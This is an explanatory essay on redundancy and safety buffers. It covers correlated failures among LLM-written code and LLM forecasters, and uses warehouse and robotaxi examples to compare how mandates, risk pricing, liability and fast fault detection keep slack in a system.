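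Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing several independent versions of a program, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. Somebody still has to test and maintain them, and models may repeat one another's mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to check for shared mistakes, using programs written by twelve models in five languages. It compares which inputs make the programs fail, then adds a manual search for common causes, because two failures that look different can come from the same misunderstanding.

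Forecasts by language models give an idea of how strong the overlap can be. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation *ρ*, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents that ran on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4. By the same formula, a hundred would be worth less than 1.5. A simulated market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but there was certainly no sign of a benefit from nine more agents.

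Buying models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. If two forecasters each give a 70% chance to something that then doesn't happen, both are wrong in the same direction, even if neither copied the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly objects that models can agree more than expected simply because they find the same questions easy or hard.

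The objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether models are becoming too similar, but it matters less to an operator choosing backups. The operator needs to know how often the backups fail together, because a joint failure can do just as much damage when the cause is a hard question as when it is a shared flaw. The safest way to estimate this is to run the backups on the operator's own work and count joint failures. If these are common, adding a different kind of check, such as a second sensor or a conventional program, is probably better than adding another model.

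### Why buffers shrink

Even a buffer of the right size tends to shrink over the years. Suppose keeping some space empty costs a warehouse operator €1,000 a day, or €365,000 a year. Without the empty space, there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that does €10 million of harm. The space prevents an expected €500,000 of harm a year, so it is worth keeping.

A manager who fills the space starts saving money immediately and has a 77% chance of going five years without an accident. After five such years, the savings have reached €1.8 million, and the colleague who argued for keeping the space empty appears to have been wrong. The next manager inherits a clean record and has even less reason to empty the space again.

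Operators can get earlier evidence by recording how much of the buffer each disturbance uses. If delays often use 0.8 seconds of a 1-second buffer, cutting it further is likely to cause problems. These records are little help in planning for a rare event, such as a blackout across a third of a city, that is unlike the small disturbances.

The second reason is that others often bear much of the harm. If €3 million of the €10 million falls on the operator and the rest on neighbours and customers, the operator's own expected loss is €150,000 a year. The operator would lose money by paying €365,000 to avoid it. Private and public interests can also conflict when firms choose software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off, because the firms' errors coincide.

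### Mandates, prices and liability

A government can require the buffer, put a price on the risk, or make the operator pay for harm afterwards. The table continues the warehouse example. A company that cares only about money will keep the buffer if going without it would cost more than €365,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost of having no buffer | Keeps the buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | €150,000 | No |
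| Mandate with a €2 million fine, 5% chance of getting caught each year | €250,000 | No |
| The same mandate, 25% chance of getting caught | €650,000 | Yes |
| Yearly charge equal to the expected harm to others | €500,000 | Yes |
| Liability for all harm | €500,000 | Yes |
| Liability for all harm, but the company can pay others only €2 million | €250,000 | No |

Rules that require slack can work before the first accident, and inspectors can check a physical margin fairly easily. But the regulator has to know how large the buffer should be, and a single figure will be too large for some operators and too small for others. A rule may also change little without inspections. Knight Capital's account, for example, exceeded its limit a year after American brokers were required to have working controls.

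Charging operators for the risk they create lets each one find its cheapest way to reduce that risk, which may not be to leave empty space. But risk is hard to measure before anything has gone wrong. A city could charge robotaxi companies for every minute that a car blocks a lane, but to reflect the harm, the rate would have to rise with the number of cars stopped at once.

Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to work out the right buffer, and operators, who usually know their own systems best, have a reason to look for weaknesses. Liability works poorly if the harm exceeds what the company owns or if nobody can say who caused it. After the Iberian blackout, for example, the grid operator and the generators blamed each other. For accidents that could bankrupt the operator, a mandate or compulsory insurance therefore seems necessary. Insurance solves the problem of limited assets, provided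 the insurer can see whether the buffer exists and charges more when it doesn't.

### When more slack is the wrong answer

Some buffers cost more than they are worth. If the yearly chance of an accident in the warehouse were 2% instead of 5%, the empty space would prevent €200,000 of harm a year at a cost of €365,000. The buffer breaks even at 3.65%. No single operator can distinguish between the 2% and 5% rates using only its own records, since one means an accident every 50 years and the other every 20. A manager who wants to cut the buffer may therefore be right. Unused capacity can also lead to deaths. If a robotaxi company takes half its cars off the road to be safe, some of its passengers will travel with human drivers, who crash more often.

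People may also use up a buffer by taking more risk. A car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a driver whose new brakes are twice as strong can go 41% faster and still stop in the same distance. The gap to the car ahead is then no safer than before, and a crash at the higher speed releases twice the energy. A planner who sees spare room in a schedule can similarly use it up by filling it. One protection is to investigate any routine use of the buffer as a fault.

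Fast detection and response can replace some slack. A system needs room roughly equal to the rate at which a problem grows multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop it. If two robots a minute arrive behind a broken one and staff need ten minutes to redirect them, the aisle must have room for 20. If a program redirects them within two minutes, room for 4 is enough, and the other 16 places can go back to normal use. Where detection is cheap, it is therefore often a better investment than extra room.

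A fault detector can also raise false alarms. Suppose that each day, each of 1,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real fault, and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 sound robots. Staff will see about one false alarm a day and one real fault every ten days. If each alarm stops an aisle, the stoppages may cost more than the saved space is worth. If staff start to ignore the alarms, the system is no longer protected by either the detector or the buffer it replaced. The detector also has to keep working during a fault, so it should not rely on the same network or power supply as the robots.

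Detecting a fault sooner can't shorten the response to it. A car still needs its full braking distance however early the warning comes, and escape routes at a junction must already be empty when the car ahead breaks down.
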